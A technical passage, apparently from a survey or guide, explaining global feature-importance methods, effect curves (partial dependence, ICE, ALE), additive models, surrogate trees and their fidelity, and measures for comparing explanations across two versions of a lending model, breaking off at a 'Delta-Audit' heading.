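Leave-one-out importance requires training a new model for each feature. Because it compares separately trained models, a small score may reflect only a difference in random seed, which alone can change the ranking.

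A more basic problem is that both permutation and leave-one-out importance remove one feature while keeping all the others. In the model x₁·x₂ from the previous section, both features are independently −1 or +1. If the outcome is exactly x₁·x₂, predicting the average gives a squared error of 1, and the full model has an error of 0. Leaving out either feature raises the error back to 1, so each has a leave-one-out importance of 1, and the two importances add up to twice the full model's improvement over the average. If the dataset instead contains two identical copies of one useful feature, leaving out either copy doesn't change the error, so both score 0.

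*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, a method designed to avoid this. Like SHAP, SAGE adds the features one at a time in every possible order, but it records the reduction in loss instead of the change in output. In the product model, the first feature added does not reduce the loss and the second removes all of it, so each feature gets a value of one half. SAGE values always add up to the model's total reduction in loss compared with using its average prediction.

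A feature's SAGE value equals the average of its local Shapley values, with their signs kept, when those values explain the model's loss instead of its output. Computing SAGE directly is much faster than averaging local explanations, which Covert and colleagues found took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

To test the measures, they trained models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets. They then calculated the correlation between the summed importance of each subset's features and the performance of the model trained on it. On German credit data, the correlation was 0.957 for both SAGE and permutation importance, but only 0.262 for leave-one-out importance. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it was 0.487 for SAGE, 0.486 for permutation importance and −0.454 for leave-one-out. The leave-one-out scores on MNIST were meaningless because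 removing a single pixel and retraining the model hardly changes its performance.

These results are strong evidence against leaving out one feature at a time when there are many features. They only weakly support choosing SAGE over permutation importance, because SAGE never beat it by more than about 0.003 on any of the five datasets.

Loss-based scores can also reveal faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a bank-marketing dataset, that feature's SAGE value fell far below its usual level. Changing the units of call duration also had a visible effect. The model stayed the same in both cases, so a change in a SAGE value does not prove that someone has updated the model. Calculating the scores also requires true outcomes, which a lender may not have until borrowers have repaid or defaulted. When outcomes arrive steadily, the method in *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli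 and colleagues, 2023) can update SAGE values continuously on a data stream.

Sarpong and Commey warn that ranking features globally by Shapley score is not automatically a good way to choose which ones to keep. If two identical features share the top score, a list of the best two may contain the same information twice.

### Correlated features

When a method removes a feature, it must replace that feature's value. Loss-based measures, like SHAP, can use either marginal values, which are chosen without regard to the person's other features, or conditional values, which are consistent with them. Some papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

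Suppose income determines an outcome exactly, and a dataset lists income in both dollars and euros. Both columns and the outcome are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, so a model that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of 1. The trained model uses only the dollar column and makes no errors.

| Measure | Dollar column (used) | Euro column (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, marginal | 2 | 0 |
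| Permutation importance, conditional | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out importance | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores in all five rows are correct, but they measure different things. Marginal permutation gives the dollar column a score of 2, more than the model's entire predictive power, because using another person's income causes larger errors than having no information. Conditional permutation gives 0 because the euro amount determines the dollar amount, so the replacement is always the original value. Leave-one-out also gives 0 because a model retrained without the dollar column can use the euro column instead.

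Conditional SAGE gives half of the credit to a column that the model never reads, because the euro amount is enough to work out the dollar amount and therefore the prediction. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it may sometimes be desirable. For example, an auditor might want to know that gender carries much of the information in a model's predictions even though it is not an input, but she would be wrong to conclude that the model uses gender directly. Conditional permutation, by contrast, always gives a score of 0 to a feature that the model ignores.

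The marginal version has a different weakness, because it tests the model on records that could not exist. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts x₁ − x₂, where the two features are identical. On real data the prediction is always 0 and the squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ stops the features from cancelling and raises the error to 3, so x₁ has a permutation importance of 2, even though it contains no information about the outcome and never changes a prediction on real data.

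A model can predict well and still use features that are unrelated to the outcome. In a simulation with 10,000 records, Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model that explained 99.7% of the variation in the test outcomes. It included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the outcome, and permutation importance marked both as relevant.

That result is misleading for a scientist who wants to learn what drives the outcome, but it is a useful warning for the engineer who maintains the model. If a software fault changed one column but not the other, the predictions would go wrong, as they do under shuffling.

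Ewald and colleagues focus mainly on what scientists can infer about the data from feature importance scores. They prove that a non-zero conditional permutation importance means the feature carries information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. A non-zero marginal permutation importance supports this conclusion only under further assumptions about independence. A score of 0 is harder to interpret in either version, because the model may have failed to learn a real relationship.

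A measure's name does not always show which version was computed. Covert and colleagues define SAGE using the conditional distribution, but their algorithm draws replacement values from the marginal distribution because the conditional one is hard to estimate, an approximation they call undesirable. SAGE values from their algorithm therefore behave more like the measure in the fourth row of the table than the one in the fifth.

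### Removing the top features and retraining

If a ranking is right, removing its top features should greatly reduce a model's performance. Covert and colleagues tested rankings on MNIST by training new models on only the highest-ranked pixels and then on only the lowest-ranked. SAGE was the best at finding useful pixels, and it was also good at finding useless ones, which most of the other methods failed to do.

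Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a version for local attributions called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each image in the training and test sets, they ranked the pixels by attribution and replaced a fixed share of the top ones with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower its accuracy, the better the attributions had identified the important pixels.

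ROAR retrains networks only to check the original model's attributions. Its users do not deploy the new networks or compare their explanations with the old ones, as a lender would with versions A and B.

Retraining is necessary because a model can fail on an altered image just because it was not trained on similar images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network had an accuracy of 76.68%. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%, so most of the first drop came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

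In a small artificial dataset, only 4 of the 16 features were informative, and the researchers deliberately ranked those four last. When they removed the top-ranked features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

In ROAR's tests on three image datasets, three popular methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did worse than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average over noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

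Hooker and colleagues recognised two limits of their test. The retrained network is a different model from the one being explained, and it can recover lost information from redundant pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can themselves be a clue. For example, if the removed pixels are exactly those of a bird, the gap still shows the bird's shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the attributions are.

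Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identified a more specific fault, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions, so it leaves in the image pixels with strongly negative attributions, which can be highly informative. For example, part of a handwritten 7 looks like a 1 and counts as evidence against 7. ROAR removes this stroke from pictures of 1s, where its attribution is positive, but leaves it in pictures of 7s, where its attribution is negative. The stroke then appears mainly in pictures of 7s, so the retrained network can use it to recognise them.

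Cai and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the pixels with the highest attributions and removing the rest. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks when 10% of the pixels remain. CIFAR10 and STL10 are collections of small photographs.

| Dataset | Random 10% | Integrated Gradients, top 90% removed | Integrated Gradients, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
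| CIFAR10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

A good method should score below random in the removal test and above random in the keeping test. Integrated Gradients failed the removal test on all three datasets, as Hooker and colleagues had found, but the same attributions passed the keeping test every time. The MNIST result is especially informative because the pixels at both ends of the ranking were almost enough to identify the digit.

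The sign issue partly explains why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well. Their scores cannot be negative, so strong evidence against a class ranks near the top and gets removed. But Hooker and colleagues also squared the scores of the simpler methods, which removes the signs, and this made them only slightly better than random. Most of the advantage therefore came from combining squaring with averaging over noisy copies.

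One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute size of their attributions, although redundant pixels can still distort the result. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top pixels. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning the network's final layer on 10% of the training data for fewer rounds. This is about 100 times faster and leaves most of the original model intact, so the test stays closer to the model that the attributions describe.

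The case for these new tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat the simpler gradient methods on theoretical grounds, and they cite its wins as evidence that the tests work. In the keeping test on CIFAR10, it led one of those methods by only 0.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet with the SwinT network, Integrated Gradients did no better than random pixels, and Cai and colleagues blamed the attribution method instead of the test.

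They may be right, since Integrated Gradients is known to miss some features that matter. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), it gives both features an attribution of 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. But they tested only image classifiers, and nobody knows how much those classifiers truly rely on each pixel. Artificial data with a known answer, like the 16-feature dataset of Hooker and colleagues, would better show whether the new tests favor the right explanations.

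## Effect curves, surrogate models and rules

An effect curve plots a model's predictions against one feature, such as income. It shows whether more income raises the score and where it stops helping, which a ranked list of features does not show. A surrogate model imitates the whole model in a form people can read, such as a small decision tree.

### One average curve or many individual ones

The best-known effect curve is the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To find its height at an income of 60, an analyst sets everyone's income to 60, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's predictions for these altered records. She then repeats this for other incomes. For feature i and value z, the formula is

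PDᵢ(z) = (1/n) × Σ f(z, x₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over n people and x₋ᵢ stands for a person's other features. In the toy loan score, if applicants have 10 years of history on average, the partial dependence of income is z + 20, the same line as for a single applicant with 10 years.

Averaging can hide strong effects. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 records in which the outcome rises by 5 per unit of x₂ when x₃ is at least zero and falls by 5 when x₃ is negative. The partial dependence curve for x₂ from boosted trees trained on these records was nearly flat because the two effects cancelled, as in the x₁·x₂ example.

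They skip the averaging and draw one curve per person, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In the simulation, some ICE curves rose steadily and others fell. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves, so the plot adds detail without losing information.

ICE curves start at different heights, which can make their shapes hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them to a common starting point. For a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston, the average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but the shifted curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested that they spread apart because predicted prices rose with age in areas with larger homes and fell with age in areas with smaller homes.

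If all the ICE curves for a feature are parallel, that feature does not interact with any other in the model. A partial dependence plot can't show this. But a plot of a thousand curves is not a short explanation, and if the curves are not parallel, the analyst still has to guess which other feature is involved in the interaction.

### Averages over impossible people

Partial dependence has another weakness when features are correlated. Suppose five applicants are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years old and have 2, 12, 22, 32 and 42 years of credit history. The model's score equals the years of credit history, except when a record has more years of credit history than years of life. No such record appeared in the training data, and the model happens to return 100 for them.

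To calculate the partial dependence at age 20, the analyst sets all five applicants' ages to 20. Three of them then have an impossible 22, 32 or 42 years of credit history, so the average score is (2 + 12 + 100 + 100 + 100)/5 = 62.8. At age 60, all five records are possible and the average is 22. The curve makes the model appear to penalise older applicants, although age makes no difference to any real applicant's score.

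| Age | Partial dependence | Average over real people of that age | Accumulated local effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 47.2 | 12 | 0 |
| 40 | 33.6 | 22 | 0 |
| 50 | 22 | 32 | 0 |
| 60 | 22 | 42 | 0 |

Some authors call the third column a marginal plot, and others call it conditional dependence. It uses only real records but is misleading in the opposite direction. Its values rise with age because older applicants have longer histories.

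Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both errors:

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals, usually with equal numbers of people in each.
2. For each person, predict the outcome with the feature at the upper edge of their interval and again at the lower edge, and subtract.
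3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

As a formula, before the shift,

ALEᵢ(z) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σ [f(zₖ, x₋ᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, x₋ᵢ)],

where the outer sum runs over the intervals up to z and the inner sum over the nₖ people in interval k. In the example, the 30-year-old scores 12 whether the analyst sets her age to 20 or 30, so the difference is zero, and the same holds for everyone else. The subtraction removes the effect of credit history because each person's history is the same in both predictions.

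The intervals must be narrow enough to avoid unrealistic combinations of feature values. A single age interval from 20 to 60 would again create a 20-year-old with 42 years of credit. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals for each continuous feature.

Apley tested the curves on simulated data in which x₂ was almost equal to x₁ and the outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. He trained a neural network on each of 50 fresh samples of 200 records. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also takes less computation. It needs two predictions per record for a whole curve, while partial dependence needs one per record for every point, or 25 times as many for a curve with 50 points.

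However, ALE is still an average. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, where the features were independent, the slopes of +5 and −5 would cancel in an ALE curve too.

### How far the curves can move

*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) derives limits on how much effect curves can change when the data or the model changes. The paper uses "robustness" for both cases.

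If the data changes but the model doesn't, a partial dependence curve can move by at most 2B × d at any point, where the model's predictions lie between −B and B. The distance d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, suppose a model returns 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Its partial dependence at x₁ = 1 is the share of people with a positive x₂, which is 0.5 if x₂ is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and 0.75 if it is spread evenly from −1 to 3. Here B is 1 and d is 0.5, so the limit is 1, four times the actual change of 0.25.

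The limit for a changed model is more useful to a lender:

|PD_A(z) − PD_B(z)| ≤ the largest value of |f_A(x) − f_B(x)|.

If the two versions' predictions differ by at most 3 points for every input, including impossible ones, their partial dependence curves also differ by at most 3 points. Suppose version B of the age model returns 0 instead of 100 for people whose years of credit exceed their age. Every real applicant keeps the same score, but the partial dependence at age 20 drops from 62.8 to 2.8. For conditional dependence, the 3-point limit on predictions only has to hold for inputs that can occur.

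The limit on how much an ALE curve can change between versions depends on the difference between the two models' slopes, multiplied by the distance from the start of the curve, so models with similar predictions can still have very different ALE curves. Suppose two features are always equal, and version B adds 0.01 × sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) to version A's output. No prediction changes by more than 0.01, and predictions for real inputs don't change at all. But for real inputs the slope in x₁ increases by 1, and so does the slope of the exact ALE curve. An estimate with wide intervals would miss most of this increase.

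Baniecki and colleagues altered datasets with random noise and with a search algorithm designed to distort the curves. The search could change the curves drastically in most cases on a diabetes dataset with 768 patients, but it often had little effect on a synthetic dataset. Partial dependence was on average more robust than conditional dependence.

Baniecki and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of neural networks for six datasets, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The ALE curves changed much less than the other two kinds. They treat this as a failure, because an explanation should change when the model changes drastically. A curve that hardly changes after an update is therefore not necessarily better than one that changes more. The experiment did not imitate a real update, however, since lenders do not update their models by adding noise to the weights.

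### Models made of curves

An effect curve summarises a model and can misrepresent it. A generalized additive model avoids this problem because it consists of curves:

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

The function g leaves the prediction unchanged for a numerical outcome and usually converts a probability to log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Plots of the d curves explain the model globally, because together they show the whole model, and locally, because adding their heights at one applicant's values gives her score exactly.

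The explainable boosting machine is a popular modern version. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes its training, which starts with a constant model. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors using only one feature, adds a small fraction of that tree to the feature's curve, updates the errors and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through the features many times, and because each step is small, the order of the features matters little.

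The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining errors. According to *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), it ranks the pairs and uses cross-validation to decide how many to include. Each included pair gets a term f_ij(x_i, x_j), which software can draw as a heatmap.

Additive models leave out interactions among three or more features unless someone adds them by hand. For example, if the outcome is x₁·x₂·x₃ and each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, every curve and every pair term is flat, and the best such model predicts 0 for every input.

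How much this reduces accuracy depends on the data. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests in which explainable boosting machines performed comparably to XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numerical outcomes, but no method was consistently best at classification. The study compared readable methods only with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy a lender loses by giving up a black box.

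*XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression and a new readable neural network with XGBoost on seven datasets, using scores with a maximum of 1. Logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are all straight lines, came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets but fell more than 0.4 behind on three others. The neural network scored within 0.07 of XGBoost on all seven. Readable models can therefore differ widely in accuracy, and the poor results of logistic regression are little evidence of how explainable boosting machines would perform.

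Pair terms also make the curves less definite. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that the split into single and joint effects is not unique. The toy loan score shows why, because these two formulas are the same function:

- 0.5 × income + 2 × history + 0.05 × income × history
- 0.7 × income + 4 × history + 0.05 × (income − 40) × (history − 4) − 8

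Income's own curve has a slope of 0.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second. A lender comparing two versions of a model must therefore split the effects the same way in both.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different training algorithms can produce additive models with the same accuracy but different or even contradictory curves. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns in rare groups. It is also hard to tell which bumps in a curve are real. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that measuring a curve's uncertainty normally means retraining the model on many resampled datasets, and they derive a method that needs less computation.

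Even an exact curve may be hard to understand. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) questions the assumption that people can understand any curve by looking at it, since some algorithms produce very complicated ones. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that a curve may also conflict with what experts know, and proposes letting experts prune or extend the model, with some loss of accuracy.

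### Fitting a surrogate

If a lender wants to keep its black box, it can train a surrogate to imitate it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a decision tree in this way:

1. Estimate the distribution of inputs from the training data.
2. Sample new inputs from this distribution and record the black box's prediction for each.
3. Choose the question, such as "Is income above 40?", that best separates the different predictions.
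4. For each branch, sample more inputs that satisfy the conditions so far, and choose the next question.
5. Stop when the tree reaches its size limit.
6. Measure fidelity by comparing the tree's predictions with the black box's on held-out inputs.

An ordinary tree algorithm has fewer records to work with at each deeper branch. Step 4 solves this because the black box can label as many new inputs as the analyst wants. But those inputs are only as realistic as the estimated distribution, so the tree may use some of its questions to sort people who could not exist.

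Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard algorithm, on all 12 combinations of task and model they compared. For a random forest that predicts prostate cancer outcomes, their tree's agreement with the forest had an F₁ score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.900, against 0.818 for CART. The forest itself scored only 0.749 on the true outcomes, and a tree with high fidelity imitates the forest's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

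They also extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk. On average, 52% of the corresponding questions matched between two trees with 2,000 samples per split, and 67% matched with 20,000. The model had not changed, so anyone comparing rules from two versions needs to allow for differences caused by the extraction itself.

### When 95% fidelity hides a failure

Suppose a lender tests a surrogate on 1,000 applicants, of whom 950 are employees and 50 are self-employed. The black box approves employees who earn more than $40,000 and refuses all self-employed applicants. All 50 self-employed applicants earn more than $40,000. A surrogate tree with only one split will split on income, because that matches the black box's decisions for the most applicants.

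| Group | Applicants | Black box approves | Surrogate approves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 950 | 570 | 570 | 100% |
| Self-employed | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 570 | 620 | 95% |

The surrogate is wrong about every self-employed applicant and doesn't show that employment status matters. The black box approves 60% of employees and none of the self-employed, while the surrogate approves 60% of employees and all of the self-employed, which reverses the apparent bias.

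Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that this kind of distortion follows from unequal errors. The surrogate's approval gap differs from the black box's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average signed errors, which is 100 percentage points here.

To detect such failures, they subtract the fidelity for the worst-served group from the overall fidelity, which gives 95 points in the example. They measured this gap on four real datasets, using additive models and small trees as surrogates. The largest gaps were for a neural network that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam. Fidelity for one racial group was 13.5 points below average with an additive surrogate and 11.5 points below with a tree. On the other three datasets, the gap never exceeded 1.5 points.

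Complete failure on a group is thus an extreme case, but an overall fidelity figure can't rule it out. Fidelity was not always lowest for the minority group. Giving each group equal weight in the surrogate's training data did not reliably help, and in one case it made the gap substantially larger. The lender therefore has to measure fidelity separately for each group it cares about, which it can do only for groups it has thought to check.

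### Rules that state where they apply

Breaking a surrogate into rules makes some of these failures easier to find, because an analyst can report how many people each rule covers and how often it matches the black box. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and this coverage. In the lending example, the rule "approve if income is above $40,000" covers 620 applicants and matches for 570 of them, or 92%. The rule "refuse otherwise" covers 380 and always matches. The lower figure shows where to look, though not that the self-employed are the problem. With three rules, every figure is 100%:

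- If self-employed, refuse (50 applicants).
- If an employee with an income above $40,000, approve (570 applicants).
- If an employee with an income of $40,000 or less, refuse (380 applicants).

Each of these rules states its full conditions, and no applicant falls under two of them. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) fits a surrogate tree and converts its paths into rules. In a rule list, by contrast, each rule applies only if no earlier rule did, so a reader must remember all the earlier rules to understand the last. Rules in an unordered set can overlap and give conflicting answers.

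Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with rule lists and unordered rule sets. The trees had higher fidelity on a control task, and the set-learning algorithm could not handle a dataset with 384 features. In a study with 46 graduate students, the trees were at least as easy to interpret as the other formats.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, learn rules with penalties, which suit models that rank items. They query a neural network about people's preferences among recipes, so they don't need its training data. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, and they have to compress the features before learning the rules.

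### Explain the black box or replace it?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should not use surrogates. Explanations of a black box "must be wrong", she writes, because a fully faithful explanation would equal the original model, and the original would then be unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a user can't know which ones.

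The first step does not hold in general, because two models can compute the same function even though one is much larger. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents a method that copies tree ensembles and can certify that the copy gives the same output for every input. Large forests can be so redundant that the exact copy is a more compact tree. This result doesn't contradict Rao's proof about simpler explanations, because by his measure a redundant forest is already simple. It also supports Rudin's practical advice, since a lender with an exact and readable copy has little reason to keep the forest.

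Rudin also objects that a surrogate can match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

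Researchers therefore distinguish external fidelity (giving the same outputs as the original model) from internal fidelity (giving them for the same reasons). *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that internal fidelity is usually measured by comparing the two models' feature rankings. This only partly answers Rudin, because the rankings depend on how the method handles correlated features, which is also the difficulty in the COMPAS case. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

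Defenders of surrogates reply that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's reasoning. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that people rely on doctors' explanations of their own judgments, even though those explanations often don't match how the doctors reached the judgments. They cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when heatmaps accompanied the AI's predictions. However, this is evidence for heatmaps of single images, not for a surrogate of a whole model. They also acknowledge studies in which explanations made joint decisions worse or increased overreliance on the AI.

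Much of the dispute depends on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tables with meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the models helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. The *XNNTab* results show that the simplest readable models can do far worse on other data, so a lender has to compare models on its own records.

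Rudin makes a strong case for replacing a black box with an additive model or a short list of rules when the replacement is just as accurate. But an outside auditor can't replace a company's model, and may only be able to send it inputs and record the outputs. A surrogate may then be the only global explanation available to her, and she should report its fidelity for each group.

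## Measuring how an explanation differs between two versions

Attributions, curves and surrogates each describe one model. The simplest way to compare two versions is the attribution change introduced in the first section, Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x).

Suppose version A returns 2x₁, version B returns x₁ + x₂, and the baseline is 0 for both features. Neither model contains an interaction, so occlusion and the Shapley value give the same attributions.

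| Input | Output of A | Output of B | φ_A | φ_B | Δφ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, +1) |
| (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (−1, +0.5) |

At (1, 1), both versions return 2, but B gets half of that from a feature that A ignores. At (1, 0.5), the features' contributions change by −1 and +0.5, which sum to the output's change of −0.5.

The changes in Shapley values (Δφ) do not always sum to the change in the output. Shapley values add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, so Δφ does not include a change that shifts both by the same amount. If version B were x₁ + x₂ + 3, every prediction would be 3 points higher than in the table, but Δφ would be the same. An analyst should therefore report the change in the baseline output alongside Δφ.

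### Five measures and how they disagree

A lender with thousands of applicants needs to reduce these differences to a few numbers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they would say two explanations of a prediction disagree. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 a different sign and 18 a different order among the top features. Twenty-four said raw values from different methods are not comparable. That objection is weaker when one method explains both versions on the same output scale, so the size of the change is worth measuring too.

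Five measures cover most of these concerns:

- **Size** is Σ|Δφᵢ|, the total change over all features.
- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k largest attributions that the two versions have in common. The Jaccard version divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of all the features, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) uses it to track how a language model's attributions for words shift during training.
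- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares each feature's share of the total. It converts the absolute attributions into shares p and q, averages them to get m, and calculates ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m). The result is 0 for identical shares and about 0.69 if the versions use entirely different features.
- **Sign agreement**, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines it, is the share of the top k features that appear in both lists with the same sign.

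Suppose version A's attributions for one applicant are 10 for income, 5 for credit history, 4 for debt and 1 for late payments. The table shows four possible updates. Overlap and sign agreement use the top two features. Only the sign agreement and size measures depend on the signs of the attributions.

| Attributions in version B | Size | Top-2 overlap | Rank correlation | Jensen–Shannon | Sign agreement |
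|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 8, 2 (all double) | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 4.4, 4.6, 1 (history and debt swap places) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 10, −5, 4, 1 (history changes sign) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 17, 1.5, 1, 0.5 (income dominates) | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0.074 | 1 |

The second update moves only 1.2 points, but it matters most to a lender that sends applicants a letter with their top two reasons, because it changes the letter. The third update makes a long credit history count against the applicant, and three of the five measures do not detect this change.

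The same conflict occurs with real models. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compared neural networks that differed only in their random starting values. Measures based on distance and on top-k overlap usually gave very different results, and which one showed more disagreement depended on the dataset and the attribution method. The paper advises against relying on either alone.

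Another approach is to test the old model's explanation on the current model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) perturbs the five features that the old model's explanation ranks highest and records how far the current model's score moves. The old explanation stayed about equally useful over time, but perturbing the current model's own top five features moved the score 25 to 30% more.

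These measures also apply to the words of a text. For additive models, an analyst can directly measure the distance between the two versions' curves.

### Noise on a fixed model

Explanations can also differ when the model has not changed. Müller and colleagues explained each input ten times with the same model and method. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. On a breast cancer dataset, the average distance between two KernelSHAP runs was about 83,000 with 25 samples, the default in the software they used. It fell to 0.45 with 50 samples and 0.21 with 125.

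The number of samples needed also varied between models, sometimes by a factor of twelve. A sample size that is large enough for version A may therefore be too small for version B, and the extra noise would look like an effect of the update.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a German loan applicant whom a neural network rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. They ran KernelSHAP five times, each time drawing 100 past applicants as the reference population. The loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. Her case was unusual, since for the median applicant three features reached the top three in at least four runs.

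They found the same problem on a larger scale with 9,000 borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting serious late payment. For each borrower, they compared all ten pairs of runs. Practically none of the pairs exceeded the threshold for notable disagreement when measured by distance, but between 10% and 65% did when measured by top-3 overlap, depending on the model and on how they sampled the reference population.

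Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. The distance threshold is based on how far apart two random divisions of the same total attribution would be. The paper's formula puts that distance at about 0.125 for this dataset. With random sampling, the explanations were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used all the training data. The overlap threshold is so low that replacing one of the three features is enough to exceed it.

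The instability is still real. With the neural network and random sampling, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs, a result that needs no threshold. Many attributions on this dataset are small and close together, so a tiny change can reorder them.

Increasing the reference population from 100 to 1,600 borrowers reduced the share of pairs with different top-3 lists from 49% to 19%. Summarising the population by clusters made repeated runs agree much more closely, but often on an explanation that differed from the one based on the full training data. For a decision tree, 89% of the top-3 lists differed in this way, compared with 6% for random sampling. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that an explanation describes the intended population.

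### Delta-Audit

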